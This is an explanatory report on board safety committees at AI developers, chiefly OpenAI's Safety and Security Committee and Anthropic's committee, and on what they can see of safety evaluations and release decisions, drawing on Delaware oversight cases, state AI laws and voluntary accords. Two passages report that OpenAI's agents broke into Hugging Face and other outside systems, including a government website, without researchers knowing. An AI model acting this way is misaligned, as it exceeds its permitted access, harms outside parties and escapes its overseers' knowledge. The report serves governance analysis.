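# Board committees that oversee catastrophic AI risk, and what they can see of safety evaluations and release decisions

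## What a board safety committee is

A board safety committee is a small, permanent group of a company's directors who oversee the danger its products pose to other people. At an AI developer, that danger includes catastrophic risk, the chance that a model contributes to mass casualties, very large damage or a loss of human control over AI. Two large developers have publicly documented committees of this kind. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a safety and risk committee in October 2026, in the papers it filed before selling shares to the public.

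### Directors, executives and committees

The board of directors is legally responsible for a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, supervises management and approves the largest decisions. Executives run the company day to day. Directors meet at intervals, and many have demanding jobs elsewhere. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Vas Narasimhan, one of the two members of Anthropic's committee according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, runs the drug company Novartis.

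The two roles overlap because executives often hold board seats. When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC, the committee's four directors included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so it was supposed to oversee the decisions of one of its own members. Altman left the committee later that year. Because of such overlaps, governance rules single out independent directors, who have no job at the company and no other tie to it that could sway them.

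A full board must cover accounts, pay, acquisitions and strategy. A committee of three or four people can read longer papers, question staff at length, and then make a recommendation to the board or, where the board has given it the power, decide for itself. Its written terms, often called a charter, set its duties, powers and membership. A standing committee continues from year to year, unlike a group that a board forms to handle a single lawsuit or merger.

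Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues report in *Recent Developments for Directors* that nearly half the boards of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, such as audit or governance. Most of these companies use AI but do not build the most capable models. The AI risks that large companies commonly disclose are risks to themselves, such as security holes, intellectual property claims and damage to their reputation. A developer whose model might help someone start an epidemic also poses a risk to the public.

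### Why the audit committee is a poor home for it

The audit committee oversees financial reports, financial controls and auditors, and boards pick its members for that work. Nasdaq's listing rules require every member to be able to read a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement. The rules don't require knowledge of virology or machine learning. The evidence the committee receives is also financial, such as ledgers, reconciliations and the auditor's opinion. A director can be excellent at this work and still be unable to judge the quality of a test of an AI model's bioweapons knowledge.

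An audit committee already has oversight arrangements that a new safety committee lacks, most importantly an outside auditor who answers to the committee and not to the finance director. But the auditor checks accounts, and adding catastrophic risk to the committee's agenda would not make the auditor competent to check a model's safeguards. The new subject would also compete for time with financial reports that have legal deadlines.

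The deeper problem is that a transaction can impose costs on people who never agreed to it, which economists call externalities. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives factory pollution and the systemic risk from banks as examples, and argues that the main accountability mechanisms in corporate law all push directors to serve stockholders' financial interests. There are already examples from AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the admissions that followed included the hacking of an Australian government website.

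Harm of this sort starts outside the developer and reaches its accounts late, as a lawsuit or a settlement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to 18 billion US dollars over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the matter at annual meetings. Because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, even a perfect forecast of its losses from a real catastrophe would leave out most of the damage.

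OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that directors of such a company may pursue the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as profit for stockholders. Directors still need test results to know what a model can do.

### Evaluations, thresholds and frameworks

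A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, evaluators tested whether Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, could help a novice build a biological weapon, and concluded that it might. Anthropic's policy treated that ability as a threshold, a level of capability that requires stronger protections. The company therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the first time one of its models had triggered them, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. The policy committed Anthropic to holding the model back if the safeguards were not ready.

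A policy like this is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Twelve companies had published one by the time of a 2025 comparison by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They say that in a good framework, when a measure of risk reaches a given level, a measure of protection must reach a corresponding level, and the developer should pause if it cannot. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had an especially simple version of this rule. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from early 2025, the company could release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing only those at "high" or below.

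Directors still have a role under such rules because the company that writes them can also rewrite them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete found that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without fully defining ASL-4, and a spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated. Anthropic also replied, correctly, that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests included in the original promise.

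The frameworks' wording also leaves room for discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Someone has to decide what is "appropriate" in the week of a launch, and a board committee could be given that job.

### Committees, internal groups and advisers

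Several bodies around a developer have "safety" or "advisory" in their names, but most are not made up of directors. OpenAI has two that are easy to confuse, the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. The SSC is a committee of the board, meant to oversee the chief executive, and it can delay a release until the company has resolved a safety concern. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal group, drawn from different parts of the company, that assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

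The members of an outside advisory council are neither directors nor employees. They can offer expertise and sometimes embarrass the company by resigning, but the company chooses what to show them and is free to ignore their advice. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with individual advisers in 2024, when it retained two former officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to advise on safety and security.

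A committee's name is a poor guide to what kind of body it is. When OpenAI founded the SSC, it put five of its own technical and policy experts on the committee beside the four directors, arranged for it to consult Joyce and Carlin, and gave it the task of making recommendations to the full board. The early SSC was therefore a board committee, an internal group and an advisory group at once. Classifying such a body requires knowing who appoints its members, whom they report to, and whether the chief executive can overrule them.

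The same questions also apply to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Like a council, the Trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. But it can also appoint four of the company's seven directors, which no council can do, and Anthropic says the Trust appointed Narasimhan to the board. The trustees do not do the directors' work themselves.

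Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, belong in none of these groups because they produce evidence but make no decisions.

### Which developers have one

The table covers only standing board committees. "Not established" means that this report has not determined whether the company has one. The company's governance page and regulatory filings would settle the question.

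| Developer | Board committee for catastrophic risk, late 2026 | On record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company (Stokel-Walker) |
| Anthropic | Yes | Safety and risk committee; members Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL) |
| Google | Not established | No finding either way |
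| Meta | Not established | No finding either way |
| Microsoft | Not established | Its framework mentions a role close to that of an executive risk officer, which is a management post (Stelling and colleagues) |
| SpaceX/xAI | Not established | SpaceX's share listing concentrated power with Elon Musk (The Straits Times) |
| Naver (South Korea) | Not established | No finding either way |

The two committees in the "yes" rows differ. Kolter told the Associated Press that the SSC deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the examples in the interview range from weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot whose poor design harms users' mental health. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, draws on the company's filing to describe Anthropic's committee as helping to oversee the safety and security of models.

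### Part-time directors and full-time experts

The people who build and test a model know the most about it. They design the evaluations, decide which results matter and write the summary. Executives approve the summary, and directors, who usually fit board work around another career, read it. The same summary is also evidence of how well the executives and their staff have done. It can mislead directors even if nobody lies, because a tester who believes that her safeguards work will naturally write a reassuring account of them.

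Audit committees face the same imbalance with the finance department, and the outside auditor exists partly to correct it. Safety testing has no established equivalent of the outside auditor. OpenAI took a step towards one in November 2026, when it agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems. But ITPro describes the audiences for their work as the public and, in the case of the evaluator Goodfire, chiefly OpenAI's researchers. It is unclear whether directors get anything from these evaluators that management has not already seen and framed.

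The summer's incidents exposed a further gap. Raj notes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that OpenAI's agents had penetrated outside computer systems without the knowledge of the company's researchers. Even fully candid executives could not have briefed the board on this the day it happened. Directors therefore depend on executives both to know what their models are doing and to pass on what they know.

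### May it act, does it know enough, does it act?

Arguments about these committees tend to conflate three separate questions: whether a committee has the authority to delay or stop something, whether it knows enough to use that authority, and whether it does use it. When a dangerous release goes ahead, a failure of any of the three looks the same from outside, but the remedies have little in common.

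OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the standard example of a board that had formal authority and used it, but could not make its decision last. The board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which was a complaint about the information it was getting. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The episode is weak evidence of how a board handles a risky model, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety.

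The SSC now has fairly strong authority. A 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general lets it halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's arrangement is less clear. According to Sharma, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate, and the full board and the Trust must both approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems create much of the risk anyway. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for release decisions to go to the board.

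How much the committee knows is less clear. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and has the right to attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and to see the information it receives about safety decisions. This access is useful, but it is largely limited to what management prepared for that board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves open which determinations reach either body.

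Outsiders know least about whether the committee acts. The Independent reported that Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. In its account, OpenAI attributes both steps to "we", which could mean the committee, the chief executive or the people running the training.

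## What the law and public agreements require of boards

No American statute requires an AI developer's board to have a safety committee. The closest requirement comes from Delaware case law, which applies to Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company because both are incorporated there. Directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about their company's gravest risks and must not ignore warnings that reach them. Newer AI statutes, a European code and a White House agreement add to this duty, but they mostly regulate the company and let it decide what its board does.

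### The duty of oversight

The duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company that pleaded guilty to a federal charge in 1995 after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. The company paid about 250 million dollars, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing and the board gained a compliance and ethics committee. He thought the reforms were modest and the claim was weak. His lasting contribution was the view that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention.

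Later courts sorted breaches into two kinds. Either the directors have no reporting system at all, or they have one and consciously ignore what comes through it. Both kinds require bad faith, which means the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

Stockholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the stockholders must first persuade a judge that most of the directors could not make that decision impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. The four rulings that follow were all made at this stage, when the judge takes the complaint's specific allegations as true.

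### Blue Bell: reports that never reached the board

Blue Bell made only ice cream. An outbreak of listeria, a food-borne bacterium, in its plants killed three people. The company recalled every product, closed its plants for months and, according to Mondaq, needed rescue financing to survive. Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The stockholder who sued alleged that none of these reports reached the board. He had found no mention of them in the minutes for that year.

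The lower court dismissed the suit because, in its view, the complaint challenged the quality of the reporting system, not its existence. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in an opinion by Chief Justice Strine. According to JD Supra, the court found that before the outbreak Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular process for management to report on it to the board, and no schedule for the board to discuss it. Blue Bell's nominal compliance with the regulator's food-safety rules did not show that the directors were monitoring anything.

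The court treated the missing committee as evidence but did not require every food company to have one. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's holding that a judge may infer bad faith when a board has made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business. A board could meet this standard without a committee by covering the subject properly in full session.

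### Clovis: the wrong measure, labelled on the slide

The case of Clovis Oncology, a drug company, is the closest to an AI developer's because its directors saw the test results. Clovis had no products on the market, and its best prospect was Roci, a lung cancer drug competing with AstraZeneca's Tagrisso to be approved first by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019), the judge's opinion, traces what the board saw over about eighteen months.

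The key figure was the objective response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink meaningfully on the drug. Clovis had chosen to run the trial under RECIST, a standard protocol in cancer research. According to the complaint, RECIST counts a response only if a later scan confirms it. Some tumours that look smaller on one scan do not on the next, and one report to the board estimated that 80% of unconfirmed responses would later be confirmed. Clovis combined confirmed and unconfirmed responses and told outsiders that the result followed RECIST.

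| Date | What the board saw | What Clovis told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | 58%, which management expected to improve as patients had their second and third scans | 58% |
| Autumn 2014 | 63% for Roci, partly unconfirmed, beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso; another slide marked Roci's rate "Unconfirmed" | The two drugs had similar response rates; then 67% for Roci |
| December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60% by mid-March, possibly less than 50% | The annual report, which the directors signed in February, repeated the earlier figures |
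| April 2015 | Between 37.1% and 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59%, in a medical journal the next day |
| October and November 2015 | 46%, marked "(Unconf + Conf)", beside a "Confirmed" figure for Tagrisso | 60% |

The results management saw grew worse during 2015. In the spring, the company's statisticians told senior clinical staff that the confirmed and unconfirmed rates were diverging. In June the chief executive saw nearly final data, 45.1% at the main dose, and wrote to a colleague that it "seems worrying". The final figure, 42%, reached management on 7 July. A week later Clovis raised more than $316 million with a prospectus that claimed 60% and that every director had signed. The opinion does not record whether the outside directors had seen the 42% figure by then. In November, after the FDA insisted on confirmed responses only, Clovis published a rate of 28% to 34%.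 Its shares immediately fell 70%, a loss of more than $1 billion.

Slights doubted that the stockholders could prove there was no reporting system, because one board committee oversaw compliance with FDA rules and the directors had reviewed detailed trial data at every meeting. But he let the suit proceed because the directors appeared to have ignored the information the system gave them. The directors argued that nothing in the complaint showed they understood such a technical point. Slights answered that many of them were experts (one was a Harvard physician who had led drug trials), that the industry knew RECIST well, and that the company had relied on this very number to raise money. He wrote that the slides should at least have prompted questions.

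The directors also argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results because Roci was on an accelerated path to approval. Slights left that dispute for later in the case. He also warned that the stockholders might struggle to show that the directors' failure had caused the loss, since the drug may not have worked.

The warnings at Clovis were easy to overlook because most were a word or two beside a number. A safety committee could have the same problem with a slide that reports how often a model refuses dangerous requests, if the testers used easier requests than the company's safety framework specifies.

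### Boeing, before and after its safety committee

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Stockholders sued, and in 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the case against the directors go ahead. As The D&O Diary (2021) summarises her ruling, the complaint adequately alleged both kinds of breach: the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, and it ignored warnings between the first crash and the second. On the facts alleged, no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and management was not required to report on it regularly. Managers received internal warnings about the aircraft that never reached the directors. After the first crash, management told the board that the plane was safe, and the board accepted this without investigating. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter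 Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

The parties settled for 237.5 million dollars, payable to Boeing itself, and a long list of reforms. Zurn's ruling in a second suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), describes the terms. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and an internal safety organisation that reports to both the committee and the chief engineer. It promised that at least three directors would have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received registers of known risks, figures on repairs to defective work, and updates on the channel for staff to raise safety concerns. Boeing also aimed to tell the board or the committee about serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

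In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. Nobody had inspected the job or recorded the removal. The committee met within a day, and some of its members planned to join a factory inspection that took place less than two weeks later. Regulators then found 97 alleged breaches of their requirements at Boeing and its supplier.

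Stockholders sued again, and 95 pages of their complaint described reports that the board had received and, in their view, ignored. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026, reasoning that many of the reports dealt with ordinary business problems, such as inexperienced workers, and that others had no clear connection with the missing bolts. She was also reluctant to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty, because boards would then have a reason to ask for less of it.

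Zurn's treatment of one recurring problem shows how lenient the test is. Boeing's workers sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2023 the audit committee learned that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that the remedies had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn did not regard this as a warning that required the board to act, because management was working on the problem and kept reporting on it. The ruling therefore protects directors who have a working committee even if the remedies they monitor are failing, and it is not evidence that the committee made the aircraft safer.

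### How far the duty reaches AI

These rulings decided whether a suit could proceed, and none found a director liable. The allegations in Marchand and Clovis were also unusually stark. An AI developer's directors would probably win a dismissal, even after a disaster, if they had met regularly, read their board papers and believed management's plan was adequate.

A larger difficulty is that courts are readier to hold directors liable for failing to monitor compliance with the law than for misjudging business risks, as Slights explains. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling that business risks "are shades of gray" while legal compliance risks "are black and white". Aviation, food and medicines have detailed safety rules, but AI developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, so a decision to release a model despite a worrying test result could look like a business judgement. AI also has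 few evaluation standards as settled as RECIST, so a judge would have less reason to assume that directors noticed when testers used a weaker one.

The duty also protects the company, not the public. The settlement money in the first Boeing case went to Boeing. At Clovis, the complaint alleged that directors saw reports of a severe heart-rhythm side effect while the company described the drug's side effects as manageable, but the stockholders sought damages for the company's loss of money and reputation. People injured by a model could bring a Caremark claim only if they owned shares. If a catastrophe destroyed the developer, a payment to the company would be worth little.

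Such suits still matter because they give stockholders access to board records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders with a proper purpose demand a company's books, and their lawyers usually make this demand before suing. The Clovis stockholders obtained about 3,000 pages, including the slides marked "Unconfirmed". Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, but it still covers board and committee minutes and the materials directors received. After the first Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could hand over to stockholders. A committee that expects outsiders to read its minutes has a reason to ask questions and record the answers.

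Stockholders often have to keep the records they receive confidential, and they usually receive them after the harm has occurred. OpenAI's structure limits access further because the SSC belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which has no stockholders. A demand by investors in the commercial company would therefore probably not cover the committee's own minutes. Anthropic's committee belongs to the board of the company that is selling shares, so the rule more clearly covers its papers.

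### What public benefit status changes

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding document. A board that delays a profitable model can therefore justify the delay as protecting other people, whereas an ordinary corporation's board might have to explain how the delay served stockholders in the long run.

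The public cannot enforce this balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to someone merely for having an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Courts will also accept a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement might have made it. Public benefit status therefore gives a cautious board a strong defence, but it does little to press a board into taking more care. It does not require a safety committee, and the Caremark duty still applies.

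OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general does not depend on stockholders at all, but it binds OpenAI alone.

### Binding statutes in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices they use to ensure it is carried out. The company chooses those practices, and the statute does not require directors to approve the framework, read evaluations or decide on releases. The statute names directors only in a provision on a channel for anonymous staff reports about serious danger. The company must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

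SB 53 may still change directors' legal position indirectly. A developer that breaks its published framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, violates California law and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework promises a certain test before release and directors see slides showing that staff ran a weaker one, they could have called this a business risk before 2026. Now it looks much more like Clovis, where the company departed from a protocol that regulators expected it to follow. No Delaware court has yet ruled on this argument. A developer can also lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

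The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It too requires large developers to describe their internal governance but does not require a board committee. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but executives could have filled that role.

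Neither state goes as far as the US rule that makes large banks maintain a risk committee of the board.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

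That chapter is more specific about boards than either state law. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, from the board in its supervisory role down to the operational teams, and to say who will give the board assurance that the measures are adequate. Under the Code, an arrangement is presumed sufficient if a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body handles oversight, and separate people own the risks, monitor them and provide assurance.

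The Code does not require a committee devoted to safety. Its model arrangement allows an existing audit committee to take on the job, and a signatory may choose another arrangement if it can show that it works.

### The White House Accord and what followed

The most direct commitment to a board committee, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also one of the weakest in law. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promised four layers of control: technical safeguards and monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

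According to the accord text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will "designate an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee is to oversee the internal teams and the internal and external auditors, receive their reports, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. If companies carry this out literally, outside evaluators would report to the committee as well as to the executives who hired them. That would address a weakness at Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing, where directors depended on what management chose to pass on.

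The word "designate" in the clause allows a company to give the task to an existing committee, such as the audit and governance committees that Thompson and colleagues describe. The clause does not define "independent", set a deadline or give the committee a say in releases. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves standards to regular meetings among the companies. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

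A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company misleads investors about keeping it. In two cases over what it had told the market, Clovis settled a securities class action for 142 million dollars in cash and stock and agreed to pay the federal securities regulator a further 20 million. A listed developer would run a similar risk if it claimed to have an independent safety committee but the committee met rarely or saw no evaluators' reports.

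Two of the six signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a publicly documented committee that fits the description. OpenAI's committee predates the Accord by more than two years. Anthropic disclosed its own within weeks of signing, although the timing alone does not show that the Accord prompted it. It is not established whether the other four have designated a committee. OpenAI's November agreement with four outside evaluators fits the promise of external assessment, but it is unclear whether it fits the promise that evaluators will report to a board committee. Professional advisers have begun to treat the Accord as a matter for directors. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), published that month by the accounting firm EY, urges boards towards more active oversight.

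## Writing the committee's terms

Under the White House Accord, six companies promised to designate a board committee, and each can write its committee's terms largely as it likes. A committee has only the powers that its board, a contract or a regulator gives it. Written terms need to specify the committee's scope, powers, right to information, reporting duties, meetings and budget, and who may change any of these. American banking law has a well-developed model for such terms.

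### The rule for bank risk committees

The Federal Reserve requires the largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) to have a risk committee of the board. *12 CFR Part 252* lists the full version of this rule, section 252.33, among the standards for companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion have a separate risk committee requirement.

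Section 252.33, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), sets five conditions for the committee. The board must approve its formal written terms. The committee must be independent, and its "sole and exclusive function" must be to take responsibility for the company's risk-management policies and oversee how the company carries them out. It must report directly to the board. It must receive and review reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly. It must meet at least quarterly and keep records of its proceedings. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has matching conditions for savings and loan holding companies.

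The words "sole and exclusive" are stricter than the newer AI agreements because they prevent a large bank from giving the job to its audit committee, which the European code allows its signatories to do. The condition about the chief risk officer is also useful because it sets who must report to the committee and how often. If no report arrives, the directors know that something is wrong and whom to ask. Blue Bell's directors had no such schedule, so they could not tell from the absence of listeria reports whether anything was wrong.

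The bank rule is less helpful on the committee's information and powers. The chief risk officer is an executive, so the committee still reads management's account. None of the five conditions lets the committee stop a particular loan or trade, the closest parallel to stopping a model's release. Banks also have government examiners who can check whether a committee does its job, and American AI developers have no equivalent.

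### Weak and strong clauses

The table shows a weak and a strong draft of each clause. The drafts are illustrations, but several of the weak ones are close to language OpenAI has used publicly.

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The committee considers significant safety matters. | The committee oversees catastrophic risk from training, testing, internal deployment and release. It decides whether a matter falls within its scope. |
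| Powers | The committee makes recommendations to the board on major releases. | The company may not release a covered model, or widen its internal use, without the committee's written approval. The committee may withdraw approval. |
| Information | Management briefs the committee on safety evaluations. | Any member may obtain any evaluation result and may question any employee or outside evaluator without an executive present. |
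| Reporting | The committee updates the board periodically. | The committee sends the board each decision in writing, with reasons and dissents. Once a year it publishes how many releases it reviewed, delayed and stopped. |
| Meetings | The committee meets as needed. | The committee meets at least quarterly, before every covered release and within 24 hours of a serious incident. It keeps minutes. |
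| Budget | The committee may ask management for resources. | The committee may hire its own advisers, and the company must pay their reasonable fees. |
| Changes | The board may amend these terms at any time. | The board may weaken these terms only with the committee's consent and after 30 days' public notice. |

The strong versions could delay harmless updates by requiring written approval for every wider internal use, and part-time directors could spend their hours on routine requests. The definition of a "covered model" is therefore important. If it is too broad, the committee will have more paperwork than it can handle, and if management controls it, a risky model can avoid review by falling just outside it.

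### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

The SSC began with a wide scope and very little power. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, its role was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions across the company's "projects and operations". Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Bret Taylor chaired both the board and the committee, and Altman helped prepare the committee's advice to the board, on which he also sat. OpenAI promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, which left it free not to disclose any it rejected.

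One of the committee's recommendations was independent oversight of safety. On 15 September 2024 the nonprofit's directors granted the SSC new authority by unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting. The next day, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described a committee of four directors that no longer included Altman or Taylor. The committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board", including authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and would approve a new safety framework with clear criteria for launches.

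The phrase "along with the full board" left the extent of the new power unclear. It could mean that either body could delay a release, or that the committee needed the rest of the board to agree. A committee that needs the board's agreement can do little more than recommend a delay, though the board may find that recommendation hard to refuse.

The third stage came out of a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan. OpenAI then revised it to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. It recorded its promises about the SSC in a memorandum of understanding with the California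 Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware announced similar commitments the next day.

The two states had leverage because OpenAI wanted them not to object to the restructuring, which may explain why the SSC's powers are on the public record in such detail. The states may not have created those powers, since under the memorandum the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. If that wording is accurate, the directors had already granted this authority in 2024, in stronger terms than the company suggested in its announcement.

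### What "safety and security" covers

The memorandum quotes one phrase from the 2024 consent, which makes the SSC responsible for overseeing "safety and security processes and practices" in the development and deployment of models at the nonprofit and the companies it controls. "Development" probably includes training and testing, so the committee should not have to wait until a model is nearly ready for release. "Deployment" could include use inside the company or mean only release to customers.

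The memorandum does not define "safety and security". The phrase could cover a model's knowledge of biological weapons, the theft of a model by a foreign government and harm to a teenager who uses ChatGPT. In paragraph 12, OpenAI separately promises to reduce risks to teenagers. The drafters may have seen this as a different subject, or California may only have wanted to stress it. Kolter has described the committee's work broadly, but a later chair could read the phrase more narrowly.

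A vague scope helps directors who want to look into something unexpected, because management cannot easily tell them that it is outside their scope. But it also makes it less clear which decisions management must bring to them. Suppose OpenAI licensed a powerful model to another company, which would run it on its own computers. One executive might see a security question that needs the SSC's approval, while another might see an ordinary commercial contract. A strong scope clause would let the committee decide whether the license needs its approval.

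Paragraph 16 also requires the commercial company to have an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors. This spares the SSC from work on accounts and auditors, but the memorandum does not divide other risks between the two committees. If an OpenAI model broke into another company's computers, the SSC would have reason to examine the model's behaviour, and the Audit & Risk Committee the lawsuits and insurance. Each could assume that the other was dealing with the failed security controls. The SSC's chair can reduce this risk by attending meetings of the commercial company's committees, which he has the right to do.

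### Approving a release and halting one

The main difference between an approval right and a power to halt is what happens if the committee does nothing. If directors can only halt a release, the company releases the model unless they learn about a problem in time and act on it. If the company needs their approval, it cannot release the model until they agree, so management has to bring them a case for release. An approval right therefore gives the committee information as well as power. OpenAI promised the SSC both information and power.

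The approval right is in paragraph 9. The SSC sits in the nonprofit, while the commercial company builds and releases the models. The nonprofit can remove the commercial company's directors, but this is a drastic way to stop one launch. The two organisations therefore agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions relating to safety and security.

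The contract requires the right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring but does not describe that practice. If the SSC had been approving every major release, the company now needs its approval for each one. If it had approved only the safety framework and received briefings on individual models, the contract might give it much less authority. OpenAI's internal procedure leaves the release decision with the chief executive or someone he designates, which fits the narrower reading slightly better, but the contract could still require the committee's agreement as well.

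Paragraph 11 states the power to halt more clearly. The SSC can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise allow it. Because the paragraph mentions thresholds, management cannot argue that the company is entitled to release any model that passes its own framework and that the committee should only check whether staff followed the steps. The SSC can halt a release because its members distrust a test, or because the framework has no threshold for the danger that worries them.

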